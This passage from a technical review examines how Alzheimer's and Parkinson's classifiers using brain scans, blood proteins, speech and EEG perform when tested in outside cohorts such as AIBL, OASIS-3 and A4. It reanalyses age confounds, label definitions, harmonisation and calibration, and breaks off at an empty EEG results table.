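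AIBL's entry rules and scanning procedures resemble ADNI's, and in both cohorts a doctor assigns the diagnosis after a series of tests. AIBL's patients were more impaired, with an average MMSE score of 20.6 compared with 23.2 in ADNI. More advanced disease is easier to see on a scan, so this difference could have hidden a small loss of accuracy.

The OASIS patients were less impaired than ADNI's, with an average MMSE score of 24.4. OASIS assigns labels from the CDR alone, so its patient group also includes people with MCI. Of the 78 OASIS patients, 56 (72%) had a CDR of 0.5, compared with 48% of ADNI's patients.

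By a rough calculation, these labels could account for between 5 and 14 points of the support-vector machine's 18-point loss. The calculation assumes that it flags 88% of people with dementia, 50% of people with MCI and 12% of normal people. If all 56 patients with a CDR of 0.5 had MCI by ADNI's rules, its balanced accuracy in OASIS would be 0.74, a loss of 14 points. This is an extreme case, because people with early dementia can also have a CDR of 0.5. Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptAD*, used OASIS-3, a later collection from the same research centre, and had clinicians' diagnoses as well as the CDR. Of the 192 people with a CDR of 0.5 whom they could classify, 126 had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia and 66 had MCI. If the same proportions applied to the older OASIS data, balanced accuracy would be 0.83, a loss of 5 points.

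Other differences may explain the rest. Women made up 82% of the normal group in OASIS and 52% in ADNI. Wen and colleagues rejected 39 of 193 OASIS scans but fewer than 1% of ADNI scans after checking how well each scan aligned with a standard brain.

### The same pattern in 2026, and an exception

Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, found the same contrast with newer methods. They trained seven models on ADNI data that included brain measurements, age, education and genetic risk. The models' AUCs for separating Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition were 0.913 to 0.935 in ADNI, 0.901 to 0.918 in AIBL and 0.689 to 0.719 in OASIS-3. All seven models' predicted probabilities were also less reliable in OASIS-3.

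Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues link the drop to OASIS-3's focus on people without symptoms, which gives it many normal participants and few patients. But neither the proportion of patients nor a misplaced cut-off affects the AUC, so the models must have been worse at ranking patients above normal participants in OASIS-3. The patients may have had milder disease, the normal participants may have been less healthy, or the measurements may have differed.

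Lepcha and colleagues had the opposite result in OASIS-3. They took a network already trained on everyday photographs and adapted it to brain scans from 597 ADNI participants by training 4% of its parameters. They fixed every choice and recorded digital fingerprints of the files before running the external test once, on 988 people. The network classified people as having normal cognition, MCI or Alzheimer's dementia. Its AUC, averaged over the three groups, was 0.745 in ADNI and 0.780 in OASIS-3. The confidence intervals overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance, but performance showed no sign of falling.

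The network's higher score in OASIS-3 is more likely due to how Lepcha and colleagues built the test set than to the network's design. Other methods in the same comparison also scored higher in OASIS-3, including a simple logistic regression on brain measurements, which went from 0.719 to 0.744. Lepcha and colleagues counted people as patients only if a clinician had diagnosed Alzheimer's dementia and the CDR was at least 0.5, and as normal only if the diagnosis and the CDR agreed. They excluded people with other dementias, kept one scan per person and prepared the scans from both cohorts with the same code.

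The researchers also scored the same predictions against a second set of labels based on the CDR alone, which moved 126 people from the Alzheimer's group to the MCI group. The AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.804. A result "in OASIS-3" therefore depends on the choice of participants and labels, and two papers naming this cohort may report quite different tests.

### When the patients are older than the controls

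An age difference between the groups in OASIS-3 also made the task easier for Lepcha and colleagues' network. The Alzheimer's patients were 5.5 years older than the normal participants, whereas the two groups in their ADNI sample were almost the same age. Brains shrink with age even in healthy people, so a classifier that responds to shrinkage will tend to give higher scores to an older group.

A larger age gap complicates one of the best-known external tests, which was run by some of the organisers of the CADDementia contest. In *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis*, Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021) trained a support-vector machine and a neural network on MRI scans from 336 Alzheimer's patients and 520 controls in ADNI. They tested both on the Parelsnoer biobank, which recruits memory-clinic patients at the eight Dutch university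 medical centres, using 199 patients with Alzheimer's dementia and 138 who had complaints but no measurable impairment.

With grey-matter maps as input, the support-vector machine's AUC fell from 0.940 in ADNI to 0.896 in the Dutch cohort (95% interval 0.855 to 0.932), and the network's fell from 0.933 to 0.876. Bron and colleagues describe the drop as minor, even though the Dutch scans came from a wide mix of machines and settings. They suggest this is because both studies used many centres and similar diagnostic criteria.

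The Dutch patients were 73.1 years old on average and the controls 63.2. The paper lists several differences between the cohorts that could have lowered performance, but does not discuss how this ten-year gap could have raised it. The table gives estimates of the AUC from classifying by age alone in each cohort, assuming that ages are normally distributed.

| Cohort | Mean age, patients | Mean age, controls | AUC from age alone |
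|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI (Bron and colleagues) | 74.9 | 74.2 | 0.53 |
| AIBL (Wen and colleagues) | 73.9 | 72.5 | 0.56 |
| OASIS (Wen and colleagues) | 75.6 | 76.5 | 0.47 |
| OASIS-3 (Lepcha and colleagues) | 75.0 | 69.5 | 0.69 |
| Dutch biobank (Bron and colleagues) | 73.1 | 63.2 | 0.76 |

The age gap's effect on the Dutch result depends on how strongly the classifier's score rises with age. If the correlation between score and age within each group were 0.3, the age gap would have pushed the two groups about 0.3 standard deviations further apart, and the AUC for patients and controls of the same age would be about 0.85. The drop in AUC from ADNI would then be 0.09, twice the published figure. Bron and colleagues could test this by comparing patients and controls of similar age, as the researchers did with the Bridge2AI voice recordings.

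People who visit a memory clinic with worries but no impairment tend to be younger than those with dementia, so the age gap is not a recruitment error, and 0.896 may be a fair estimate of how well the classifier would sort these two groups in a Dutch clinic. But a doctor already knows each patient's age, so the scan would add less to the diagnosis than one might expect from that figure.

### Predicting who will develop dementia

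Results are worse for predicting which people with MCI will progress to dementia within 36 months. Wen and colleagues' networks had balanced accuracies of 0.69 to 0.74 on held-out ADNI participants, but 0.44 to 0.64 in AIBL. The whole-brain network did no better than chance in AIBL, scoring 0.52 after training on one scan per person and 0.50 after training on repeated scans. The support-vector machine scored 0.75 and 0.76 in ADNI, but 0.60 and 0.68 in AIBL.

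Only 33 people in AIBL had MCI and a known outcome; 20 progressed and 13 did not. If a classifier's true balanced accuracy were 0.74, samples of this size would give results from about 0.59 to 0.89. Chance could therefore explain a score of 0.60, but probably not one of 0.50.

Wen and colleagues suspect that age caused the loss in performance. AIBL's participants with MCI were more than four years older than ADNI's, in both the stable and the progressive groups. A network that had learned how much brain shrinkage at age 72 predicts dementia could misclassify normal ageing at 77 as disease. Participants with normal cognition or dementia differed in age by less than two years between the cohorts, and the classifiers separated those groups almost as well in AIBL as in ADNI. Since those scans came from the same study as the MCI scans, this suggests that differences between participants caused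 more of the loss than differences between scanners. The evidence is not conclusive, because the signs of future dementia are subtle and a small difference between scanners could reduce performance more on this task.

In the Dutch cohort, Bron and colleagues tested how well the classifiers predicted progression to dementia in 139 people with MCI, 48 of whom progressed. The support-vector machine's AUC fell from 0.756 in ADNI to 0.665 (95% interval 0.576 to 0.760), and the network's from 0.742 to 0.702. Some of this loss may come from how they defined the outcome. In ADNI they recorded whether people progressed within three years, but in the Dutch cohort they used the last available visit, to keep as many people as possible. The stable Dutch group averaged only 2.2 years of follow-up. Some of that group would probably have progressed by the third year, so some predictions scored as errors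 would have been correct over three years. The Dutch cohort also included every type of MCI, while the MCI in ADNI mainly affected memory.

In *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline*, Hüppi, Langer and Vieira (2026) predicted how fast each person's test scores would worsen per year, rather than a yes-or-no outcome. They used 1,237 people from ADNI and 662 from OASIS-3, and measured performance by R², the share of the variation in decline that a model explains. When tested within their own cohort, models that combined brain scans with other data explained 41% (ADNI) and 42% (OASIS-3) of the variation in yearly change on a detailed version of the CDR, and 33% in both cohorts for the MMSE. When applied to the other cohort, models explained between 18% and 35%.

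A model trained and tested in OASIS-3 did as well as one trained and tested in ADNI, so the loss in performance came from moving between cohorts, not from decline being harder to predict in OASIS-3. According to Hüppi and colleagues, differences in how fast the participants declined did not explain the loss. Surplus inputs did not seem to be the main problem either, because models restricted to the most useful inputs performed about the same in the other cohort (18% to 34%).

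### Matching people across cohorts

If a model performs worse in a second cohort because the participants differ, the drop should shrink when researchers test only people who resemble the training cohort. Birkenbihl and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts when people without dementia will develop it. They trained the model on ADNI and tested it on AddNeuroMed, the European cohort whose procedures were aligned with ADNI's.

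The participants still differed substantially. People with MCI in AddNeuroMed were on average three years older than those in ADNI and had ten years of education compared with 16. Women made up 55% of the AddNeuroMed group and 41% of the ADNI group. Of 200 measurements available in both cohorts, 136 differed significantly between the two MCI groups.

Birkenbihl and colleagues used propensity-score matching to find comparable people in the two cohorts. They first used logistic regression to estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that they belonged to ADNI rather than AddNeuroMed, based on age, sex, education, MMSE score and copies of the APOE ε4 gene variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Two people can have the same score even if one is older and the other less educated.

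For each ADNI participant, the researchers then looked for AddNeuroMed participants whose propensity score was within one standard deviation of that participant's. If there were several, they picked one at random. Nobody could be matched twice. They discarded the AddNeuroMed participants who had no match and ran the model on the rest. Because the random choices affect who remains, they repeated the procedure 100 times and averaged the results.

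Narrowing the permitted distance, called the caliper, makes the groups more similar but leaves fewer people to test. According to earlier research that Birkenbihl and colleagues cite, a caliper of one standard deviation removes about 75% of the original difference between groups, and a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations removes 98%. With the wider caliper, education still differed after matching. In a separate comparison of the MCI groups, an average of 23 measurements differed significantly after matching, compared with 67 in random samples of the same size.

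The model's C-index, which extends the AUC to events that happen at different times, was 0.83 in cross-validation on ADNI and 0.81 on all 244 AddNeuroMed participants with usable data. It was 0.88 on the matched participants, who numbered 164 on average. The AUC for predicting dementia six years ahead also rose, from about 0.81 to 0.88.

Birkenbihl and colleagues conclude that differences between cohorts can strongly affect a model's measured performance. This is plausible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. The model scored only 0.02 lower in AddNeuroMed than in ADNI, so there was little loss for matching to recover. Its score on the matched people was also higher than its score in ADNI, which suggests that these people were easier to predict or that the result was partly luck.

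Only 20 of the matched participants developed dementia, so a C-index of 0.88 is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. Repeating the matching 100 times shows how much the result varies with the random choices made in matching, but every repetition draws on the same 244 people, 30 of whom developed dementia.

The initial loss may have been small mainly because the model did not rely on brain scans alone. It also used the MMSE, the CDR and whether a person had MCI at the start. In the ADNI training data, 39% of people with MCI developed dementia, compared with 4% of normal participants. Knowing only who had MCI would give an AUC of about 0.70, and this information is likely to remain useful in any cohort.

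Because of the matching, the 0.88 applies only to Europeans who resemble ADNI volunteers, and about a third of the available participants did not. A clinic could use the same method to identify patients for whom the model has little relevant training data, but it would need another way to diagnose them.

### Losses from scanners and losses from people

A new cohort usually differs in both scanners and participants. To separate the effects, researchers can keep the participants fixed and change only how they process the images. Massaroli, Chaves and colleagues (2025) include such an experiment in *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations*. They trained three types of neural network on PET scans from ADNI and tested them on scans from FLENI, a neurological institute in Buenos Aires. The scans show how much glucose each part of the brain consumes, which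 falls in regions affected by Alzheimer's disease.

The brightness of a PET scan varies with the machine and its settings, so researchers rescale the scans before training. In one version of the experiment, Massaroli and colleagues rescaled every scan with the same average and standard deviation. In another, they used each scan's own average and standard deviation, which removes overall differences in brightness between machines.

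| Brightness scaling | AUC in ADNI | AUC in FLENI, 594 scans | AUC in FLENI, 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same values for all scans | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Each scan's own values | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The change made almost no difference in ADNI, so internal validation would not have shown that it mattered. In Argentina, it recovered about half of the loss on the larger set and a quarter on the smaller one. The people and their diagnoses were the same in both versions, so the recovered part of the loss came from the images.

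The labels are one of several possible causes of the remaining loss. For this experiment, Massaroli and colleagues left out ADNI participants whose MCI neither progressed nor followed a period of normal cognition, which removed many ambiguous cases. Both Argentine groups could include people with MCI. When the researchers trained one of their networks on all three ADNI groups, its AUC in ADNI was 0.84, compared with 0.97 on the easier two-group task. Its results in Argentina rose slightly, from 0.80 and 0.71 to 0.82 and 0.74. A three-group AUC is not strictly comparable with a two-group one, but much of the apparent drop probably reflects how easy the ADNI test was.

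The two Argentine sets also differ in how doctors reached the diagnosis. In the larger set, the diagnosis depended partly on the same glucose scan that the network analysed, which makes the network's output more likely to match it. The smaller set used spinal fluid or amyloid PET, so its lower AUC is probably the better estimate of how well the network detects Alzheimer's disease. The results do not show whether testing in a Latin American population affected the network's performance, because the scanner and the definition of the disease also changed.

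Differences in software can have the same effect as differences in machines. Lepcha and colleagues used brain measurements made with one version of the FreeSurfer program for ADNI and an older version for OASIS-3. Among normal participants, the typical brain volume relative to head size was 5% smaller in OASIS-3. The OASIS-3 participants were five years younger and should have had slightly larger volumes, so the bias probably came from the software or the scanners.

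Even so, the AUC of the logistic regression that used these measurements did not fall in OASIS-3. A bias that shrinks everyone's measurements by a similar proportion hardly changes how people rank, but it can move many of them across a fixed cut-off, so accuracy may fall while the AUC stays the same. Something similar may have happened in the Dutch test, where accuracy differed more clearly from ADNI's than the AUC did.

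New scanners do not always make a classifier less accurate. AIBL scanned its participants on different machines in a different country, but with procedures based on ADNI's, and most of Wen and colleagues' classifiers separated dementia from normal cognition as well there as in ADNI. When a classifier's ranking of patients worsens as much as it did in Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues' OASIS-3 test, differences in severity or diagnosis are at least as likely a cause as the machines. To identify the cause with confidence, researchers would need to scan the same people on both sets of machines, or test volunteers and ordinary patients on the same machine.

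### Harmonisation

Harmonisation tries to remove the effects of scanners from the data. A widely used method, ComBat, was originally developed for gene measurements. It models each brain measurement y of a person on scanner i as

y = α + βX + γᵢ + δᵢε

Here α is the overall average, and βX is the expected effect of characteristics such as age and sex. The scanner adds a constant error γᵢ and multiplies the person's individual variation ε by δᵢ. ComBat estimates γᵢ and δᵢ for every scanner, then subtracts γᵢ from the measurement and divides the individual variation by δᵢ. If a new scanner made every hippocampus look 385 mm³ too small, γᵢ would be −385 and ComBat would add 385 mm³ back.

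ComBat cannot separate a scanner's error from a real difference between the people scanned on it unless X includes that difference. If one hospital's patients have smaller hippocampi because their disease is more advanced, and the model does not account for severity, ComBat will remove part of the disease's effect as if it were scanner error. A hospital could avoid this by estimating the correction from healthy people only. With 50 of them, it could measure a scanner's shift to within about 0.3 standard deviations, but only if they were similar to ADNI's normal participants in age and health.

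Moving a classifier's cut-off can correct for a new scanner that shifts everyone's score by the same amount. If a classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.88, a shift of one standard deviation would lower it to 0.78, and moving the cut-off by the same amount would restore it to 0.88. No cut-off could restore it if balanced accuracy fell to 0.78 because the new patients had milder disease and their scores overlapped more with those of the controls.

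### Pooling cohorts

Training on several cohorts together exposes a classifier to more scanners and more kinds of people. But if the proportion of patients differs between cohorts, the classifier can use the cohort as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In Wen and colleagues' data, half the people in ADNI were patients, compared with 15% in AIBL. A classifier trained on both could learn to recognise which cohort a scan came from and give higher scores to ADNI scans. This would give an AUC of 0.69 on the pooled data even if the classifier detected no signs of the disease.

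Researchers can prevent this by balancing the groups within each cohort, and detect it by holding out an entire cohort for testing. A random split of the pooled data would hide the problem, because every cohort would appear in both the training and test sets.

More scans of the same people are a poor substitute for scans from another cohort. When Wen and colleagues added repeated scans of their ADNI participants to the training data, balanced accuracy in OASIS changed by between −4 and +7 points, depending on the classifier. The support-vector machine gained one point but still scored about 17 points lower in OASIS than in ADNI.

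### Training for unfamiliar scans

Domain generalisation methods try to prepare a network for unfamiliar cohorts without using any data from them. One such method, MixStyle, alters the network's internal representation of each scan during training. At a chosen layer, let x be a value in the representation of one scan, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and let μ₂ and σ₂ be the mean and standard deviation for another scan. MixStyle replaces x with

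σₘ(x − μ₁)/σ₁ + μₘ

where μₘ and σₘ are random blends of the two scans' values. The spatial pattern stays the same, while properties that often reflect the scanner, such as contrast, change. The network sees many such variations with the same diagnosis, which should teach it to ignore them.

Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order domain generalization in magnetic resonance-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, extended MixStyle to also vary skewness, the asymmetry of the values. They trained a network to separate normal cognition, MCI and Alzheimer's dementia in 4,647 people from NACC's American research centres, then tested it on 3,126 people from three other cohorts. The results are F1 scores averaged over the three diagnostic groups and ten training runs.

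| Test cohort | Ordinary training | Extended MixStyle | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.487 | 0.513 | 2.7 points |
| AIBL | 0.557 | 0.609 | 5.3 points |
| OASIS-3 | 0.505 | 0.539 | 3.4 points |

The gains were modest in all three cohorts, and after correction for multiple comparisons they were statistically significant in ADNI and AIBL but not in OASIS-3. With ordinary training, the OASIS-3 score varied from 0.461 to 0.546 depending only on the random starting point, a difference larger than any of the gains. A researcher who trained each version only once could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

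Batool and colleagues also compared 11 existing methods, most designed to cope with new cohorts. In ADNI, none scored higher than ordinary training, and the original MixStyle scored lower in all three cohorts. Their own extension of MixStyle helped when applied at the second layer of the network, but when it was applied at the second and third layers together, the score fell to 0.450 in AIBL and 0.416 in OASIS-3. They had chosen the second layer using only NACC data, so the favourable result does not come from tuning on the test cohorts.

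These methods vary only the appearance of scans, so they offer little protection when the patients are milder or the diagnosis is defined differently. Domain adaptation also uses data from the new cohort. Some versions need only unlabelled scans and train the network to form similar internal representations of both cohorts. This can make the network less accurate if the cohorts contain different proportions of patients, because it may represent healthy people in one cohort like patients in the other. Other versions continue training on a small number of local people with known diagnoses, which can also adapt the network to a different definition of the disease. The hospital then needs to test the adapted network on a separate group of local patients, because the original external result no longer applies.

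## Blood, speech, EEG and movement classifiers tested in a second cohort

Blood tests, voice recordings and EEG cost less than brain scans, and researchers hope to use them far beyond specialist centres. A model built on these measurements can keep its performance in one outside cohort and lose nearly all of it in another.

### One blood model in three cohorts

The levels of several proteins in blood plasma change as Alzheimer's disease develops. Phosphorylated tau, which laboratories measure as p-tau181 and p-tau217, rises. GFAP, a protein from the cells that support neurons, also rises. The ratio of Aβ42 to Aβ40, two amyloid fragments, falls.

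In *Individualized prediction of clinical progression to dementia using plasma biomarkers*, Honey, van Maurik and colleagues (2025) used blood proteins to predict which people with MCI would develop dementia. They fitted Cox regressions, which are standard statistical models of the time until an event, to data from 253 patients of an Amsterdam memory clinic. The model for Alzheimer's dementia combined GFAP and p-tau181 with age, sex and MMSE score. Two similar models predicted dementia of any cause. They then applied the models to MEMENTO, which follows patients of 26 French memory clinics, and to AIBL, which recruited volunteers from the Australian public.

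| | Amsterdam | MEMENTO | AIBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with MCI | 253 | 782 | 265 |
| Median age | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Developed Alzheimer's dementia | 36% | 13% | 39% |
| C-index, Alzheimer's dementia (GFAP and p-tau181) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| C-index, any dementia (GFAP) | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| C-index, any dementia (p-tau217) | 0.75 | not tested | 0.54 |

A C-index of 0.5 is no better than chance, so all three models were nearly useless in AIBL. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. The Alzheimer's model had a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.76 in Amsterdam, and its AIBL estimate should be about as precise because AIBL had slightly more cases. Laboratory differences are also unlikely to explain it. AIBL measured p-tau217 in plasma with the same type of kit as Amsterdam, and the model did well in MEMENTO even though that cohort measured p-tau181 in serum, the fluid left after blood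 clots.

Honey and colleagues suspect that the recruitment setting explains the difference, since MEMENTO's participants came from memory clinics and AIBL's did not. But AIBL's volunteers developed Alzheimer's dementia as often as the Amsterdam patients, so they were not a low-risk group. Age may matter more. In the GFAP model, each additional year of age lowers the predicted risk by 3% among people with the same GFAP, sex and MMSE score. The middle half of AIBL's participants were between 71 and 81, so predicted risk falls by about a quarter across that range. The researchers suggest that abnormal proteins are rarer in midlife and so indicate a more aggressive disease, while in old age other illnesses also contribute to decline. A model fitted to 66-year-olds could therefore rank the risk of 80-year-olds badly. Wen and colleagues' scan classifiers also lost much of their ability to predict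 dementia in AIBL's older MCI group.

The 0.81 in MEMENTO may partly reflect a spectrum effect. MEMENTO classified people with a CDR of 0.5 as having MCI, and few of them developed dementia. A group that includes many people with little or no disease is easier to rank than one in which most people are already ill, so the higher figure is not evidence that the model works better in France than in the clinic where it was developed.

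### When the ranking holds and the predictive values do not

Amyloid PET is expensive, so researchers have built many models to predict its result from blood tests. In *Pairwise External Validation of Plasma Biomarker–Based Machine Learning Models*, Zandi (2026) built such models in two cohorts and tested each model in the other cohort. ADNI included 885 people ranging from normal cognition to dementia, and A4, a dementia prevention trial, included 822 people without symptoms. The models used p-tau217 and other plasma proteins, demographic data and the APOE ε4 gene variant.

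The classifiers transferred almost perfectly between cohorts when judged by AUC. A logistic regression trained in ADNI had an AUC of 0.900 there and 0.871 in A4, while one trained in A4 had an AUC of 0.870 in A4. Training in a different cohort therefore did not lower the AUC, and the small drop arose because A4's participants were harder to classify. However, the negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, fell from 83% in ADNI to 64% in A4.

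| Logistic regression | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in ADNI, tested in A4 | 69% | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| Trained in A4, tested in ADNI | 87% | 73% | 74% | 87% |

The published rates imply that the ADNI model missed 159 of the 509 people with amyloid in A4. Amyloid was more common in A4 (62% of participants) than in ADNI (46%), which makes any negative result more likely to be wrong. At ADNI's frequency, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a negative predictive value of 77%, so the difference in amyloid frequency explains about two-thirds of the fall from 83% in ADNI to 64% in A4.

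The low sensitivity probably comes from how Zandi rescaled the data. The two cohorts used different assays, or laboratory tests, and the average p-tau217 was 0.36 in ADNI and 0.17 in A4. Zandi rescaled each protein within each cohort to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes the difference between assays, but it also removes any real difference in how many people have amyloid. When more people in a cohort have high p-tau217, the cohort's average rises, so each of them gets a lower rescaled value and is more likely to fall below the cut-off. The reverse test fits this explanation, because the A4 model had a high sensitivity in ADNI, where fewer people had amyloid, and flagged too many people.

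The predicted probabilities shifted in the same way. By Zandi's calibration figures, A4 participants with a predicted probability of 50% actually had amyloid about 72% of the time. In the reverse test it was about 29%. (The paper describes the direction of these errors the other way round, but a positive calibration intercept, as in A4, means that predictions were too low.)

The negative predictive value of 64% would also change in a general screening programme. If 25% of the people screened had amyloid and the model kept its sensitivity and specificity, 90% of negative results and 73% of positive results would be correct. A clinic that mainly wanted to rule out amyloid could also lower the cut-off. If the scores were normally distributed, a cut-off that caught 90% of cases in A4 would raise the negative predictive value there to about 79% but lower specificity to about 63%.

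### Blood values from different kits

Kits for measuring p-tau217 capture the protein with antibodies and convert the resulting signal into a concentration. Different manufacturers' kits can give very different concentrations for the same blood sample. Honey and colleagues published an online calculator for their dementia models, but warn that it applies only to values from the measuring platform and specific kit lots they used.

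Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for the prediction of amyloid PET positivity using plasma biomarkers*, trained a model on 170 people from a Florida research centre, using plasma proteins, cognitive scores, APOE genotype and MRI, and tested it on 129 people from ADNI4, a recent phase of ADNI. The average p-tau217 was 0.69 pg/mL in Florida and 0.20 in ADNI4, while the average Aβ42 was 8.6 in Florida and 27.3 in ADNI4. The model relied most on the ratio of p-tau217 to Aβ42. Calculated from these averages, the ratio was about 11 times as high in Florida, far more than differences between the participants could plausibly explain. With the proteins on their original scale, the model classified nearly everyone in ADNI4 as amyloid-negative.

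After the researchers rescaled the two cohorts separately, the AUC was 0.636 in ADNI4, compared with 0.891 in cross-validation in the Florida cohort. Accuracy in ADNI4 was 63%, whereas classifying everyone as negative would have been 64% accurate.

A model trained and tested within ADNI4 by the same method had an AUC of only 0.545, so the change of cohort may not explain the drop of 0.26. The Florida model's 0.636 in ADNI4 was at least as good, although with 46 amyloid-positive people either figure could be off by about 0.1. The researchers attribute the poor results partly to ADNI4's participants, two-thirds of whom had normal cognition. That is hard to reconcile with Zandi's results, in which blood models had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.87 for 436 cognitively normal ADNI participants. Something specific to these 129 people's data, or to how the researchers prepared the data, probably lowered both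 scores, so the 0.636 is weak evidence of how well blood models transfer to new cohorts.

### Speech in other languages and tasks

The best-known competitions in this field, ADReSS (2020) and ADReSSo (2021), gave every team the same balanced groups of patients and controls, which made methods easier to compare. The recordings came from the Pitt corpus, so the results were internal validation and did not show whether a classifier would work in another clinic or language.

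Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, trained speech classifiers on three collections of recordings and tested them on a fourth. The classifiers had to distinguish healthy speakers from a single group of people with MCI, Alzheimer's disease or other impairments. One classifier used XLM-R, a multilingual language network, to convert transcripts into numbers, and another used wav2vec 2.0 to convert the audio.

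| Test collection | Language and task | Speakers | AUC, transcripts | AUC, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC | Mandarin, mixed tasks | 116 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Pitt | English, picture description | 291 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| TAUKADIAL | Mandarin, connected speech | 169 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Chou | Mandarin, picture description | 87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Language does not explain these differences. The transcript classifier reached 0.74 on English when it was trained only on Mandarin. On NCMMSC it was at chance (95% interval 0.41 to 0.63), even though two of the three collections used to train it for that test were in Mandarin. NCMMSC mixes picture description with free conversation and a word-fluency test, so the task may matter more than the language.

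The scores on Chou are suspiciously high. Its patients had only mild impairment, which is usually hard to detect, yet both classifiers were almost perfect. TAUKADIAL and Chou both average exactly three recordings per speaker, and the sound classifier did well only on these two. The two collections may share recording conditions or even speakers. Lu and colleagues labelled speakers separately in each collection, so anyone who appeared in both would have counted as two people.

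The researchers also examined 70 speech markers, such as pause length and vocabulary. For 59 of them, the difference between patients and healthy speakers changed direction between collections. For example, patients were silent for a larger share of the recording than healthy speakers in three collections and for a smaller share in NCMMSC. The count of 59 includes any change of sign, however small. A marker unrelated to disease has a one in eight chance of agreeing in direction across all four collections, so about 61 of 70 such markers would also have shown a conflict. The finding suggests that most of these markers carry little consistent information, but it is weaker evidence that real effects reverse. Pronoun use was one of the exceptions. Impaired speakers used proportionally more pronouns in all four collections, perhaps because they had trouble finding nouns.

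Lu and colleagues tried to improve the worst result by combining the transcript score with four markers chosen from the training collections. With most of the weight on the markers, the AUC on NCMMSC rose from 0.520 to 0.615. The 95% interval for this gain was −0.004 to 0.195, so the gain could be due to chance.

*The PARLO Dementia Corpus* describes earlier research which found that some sound features transfer between languages, while features of wording may need models adapted to each language. In Lu and colleagues' tests, transcripts gave better results than sound on average (0.77 compared with 0.69). Comparisons between languages rarely change only the language. The collections in *Synergizing Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Alzheimer Detection with Language-Invariant Multimodal Bi-Geometric Adversarial Learning* (2026) include English speakers describing a picture, Spanish speakers reading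 aloud in controlled acoustic conditions and Greek speakers in home-like surroundings. A classifier may therefore fail on the Greek recordings because of the surroundings rather than the language.

### Parkinson's speech

Many of the high accuracies reported for Parkinson's disease classifiers come from the Oxford voice dataset, which includes only eight healthy people. Even if a classifier classified all eight correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity would extend down to 68%. Larger datasets now exist, but *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) notes that results on early disease are hard to compare because studies use different datasets, languages, tasks and evaluation methods.

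Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, changed the test conditions in stages. They used recordings of Spanish, German and Czech speakers holding a vowel, repeating syllables quickly or reading a passage aloud. A logistic regression used inputs from nine pre-trained speech networks and one hand-designed set of acoustic features to separate people with Parkinson's disease from healthy speakers.

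| Test recordings | Average change in balanced accuracy from cross-validation |
|---|---|
| Second take by the same test speakers | −1.9 points |
| Other Spanish speakers, in noisier or cleaner conditions | −12.5 points |
| A collection in another language | −16.3 points |

Recording conditions alone may not explain the 12.5 points, because the noisy and clean recordings also came from different people, with only 40 in the noisy set. Still, on the reading task, classifiers trained on clean recordings lost 16.3 points on noisy ones, while those trained on noisy recordings lost only 6.6 points on clean ones. Classifiers using hand-designed features lost the most, 32.4 points on average. In one syllable test they lost 59 points, so balanced accuracy was at most 41%, worse than guessing. The classifier must have relied on features whose relationship to the diagnosis was reversed in the new recordings.

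The patients differed in time since diagnosis as well as language. The average was seven months for the German speakers and nearly 11 years for the Spanish speakers. Networks pre-trained on many languages had no consistent advantage over those pre-trained only on English, which suggests that language was not the main difficulty.

To test whether the classifiers recognised Parkinson's disease specifically, Kopar and colleagues then applied them to TREND, a German cohort whose members had taken spoken cognitive tests. They used data from 18 people with Parkinson's disease and 36 with dementia, each group with matched controls. Only nine of 540 combinations of network, task and training collection separated the Parkinson's patients from their controls with both an AUC and a balanced accuracy above 0.6. None of the nine reliably separated Parkinson's disease from dementia, and the best German-trained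 classifier gave both groups of patients higher scores than their healthy controls.

The researchers interpret this as a general sign of illness that remains detectable after transfer, but the evidence is thin. With 18 people per group, a classifier that guessed at random would exceed an AUC of 0.6 about 15% of the time, so nine successes in 540 attempts may be luck. The clearer finding is that hardly any classifiers transferred to TREND, where the speaking task was new, although the language was the same for the German-trained classifiers.

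Some researchers adapt the classifier instead of testing it unchanged. In *Towards a Generalizable Speech Marker for Parkinson's Disease Diagnosis*, Siniukov, Xing and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a network for datasets in English, Italian and Spanish.

### EEG at unseen centres

EEG equipment varies in the number and position of its electrodes and in how often it samples the signal. Belloli, Bruno and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of EEG-Based DEMENTIA Classifiers*, combined recordings of more than 700 people from centres in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Brazil and Turkey. The equipment ranged from 21 channels sampled 200 times a second to 128 channels sampled 2,048 times a second. The researchers processed all recordings the same way, averaged each measure over the whole scalp so that the number of electrodes mattered less, and trained random forests with default settings. They evaluated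 the classifiers by cross-validation within each centre, by cross-validation on data pooled from several centres, and by training on all centres but one and testing on the one left out.

The table compares training in the same centre with training only on the other centres for separating Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. With pooled data, the AUCs were 0.73 to 0.83. The last column gives the estimated AUC from classifying by age alone, assuming normally distributed ages.

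| Centre | Patients / controls | AUC, trained in the same centre | AUC, trained elsewhere | AUC from age alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
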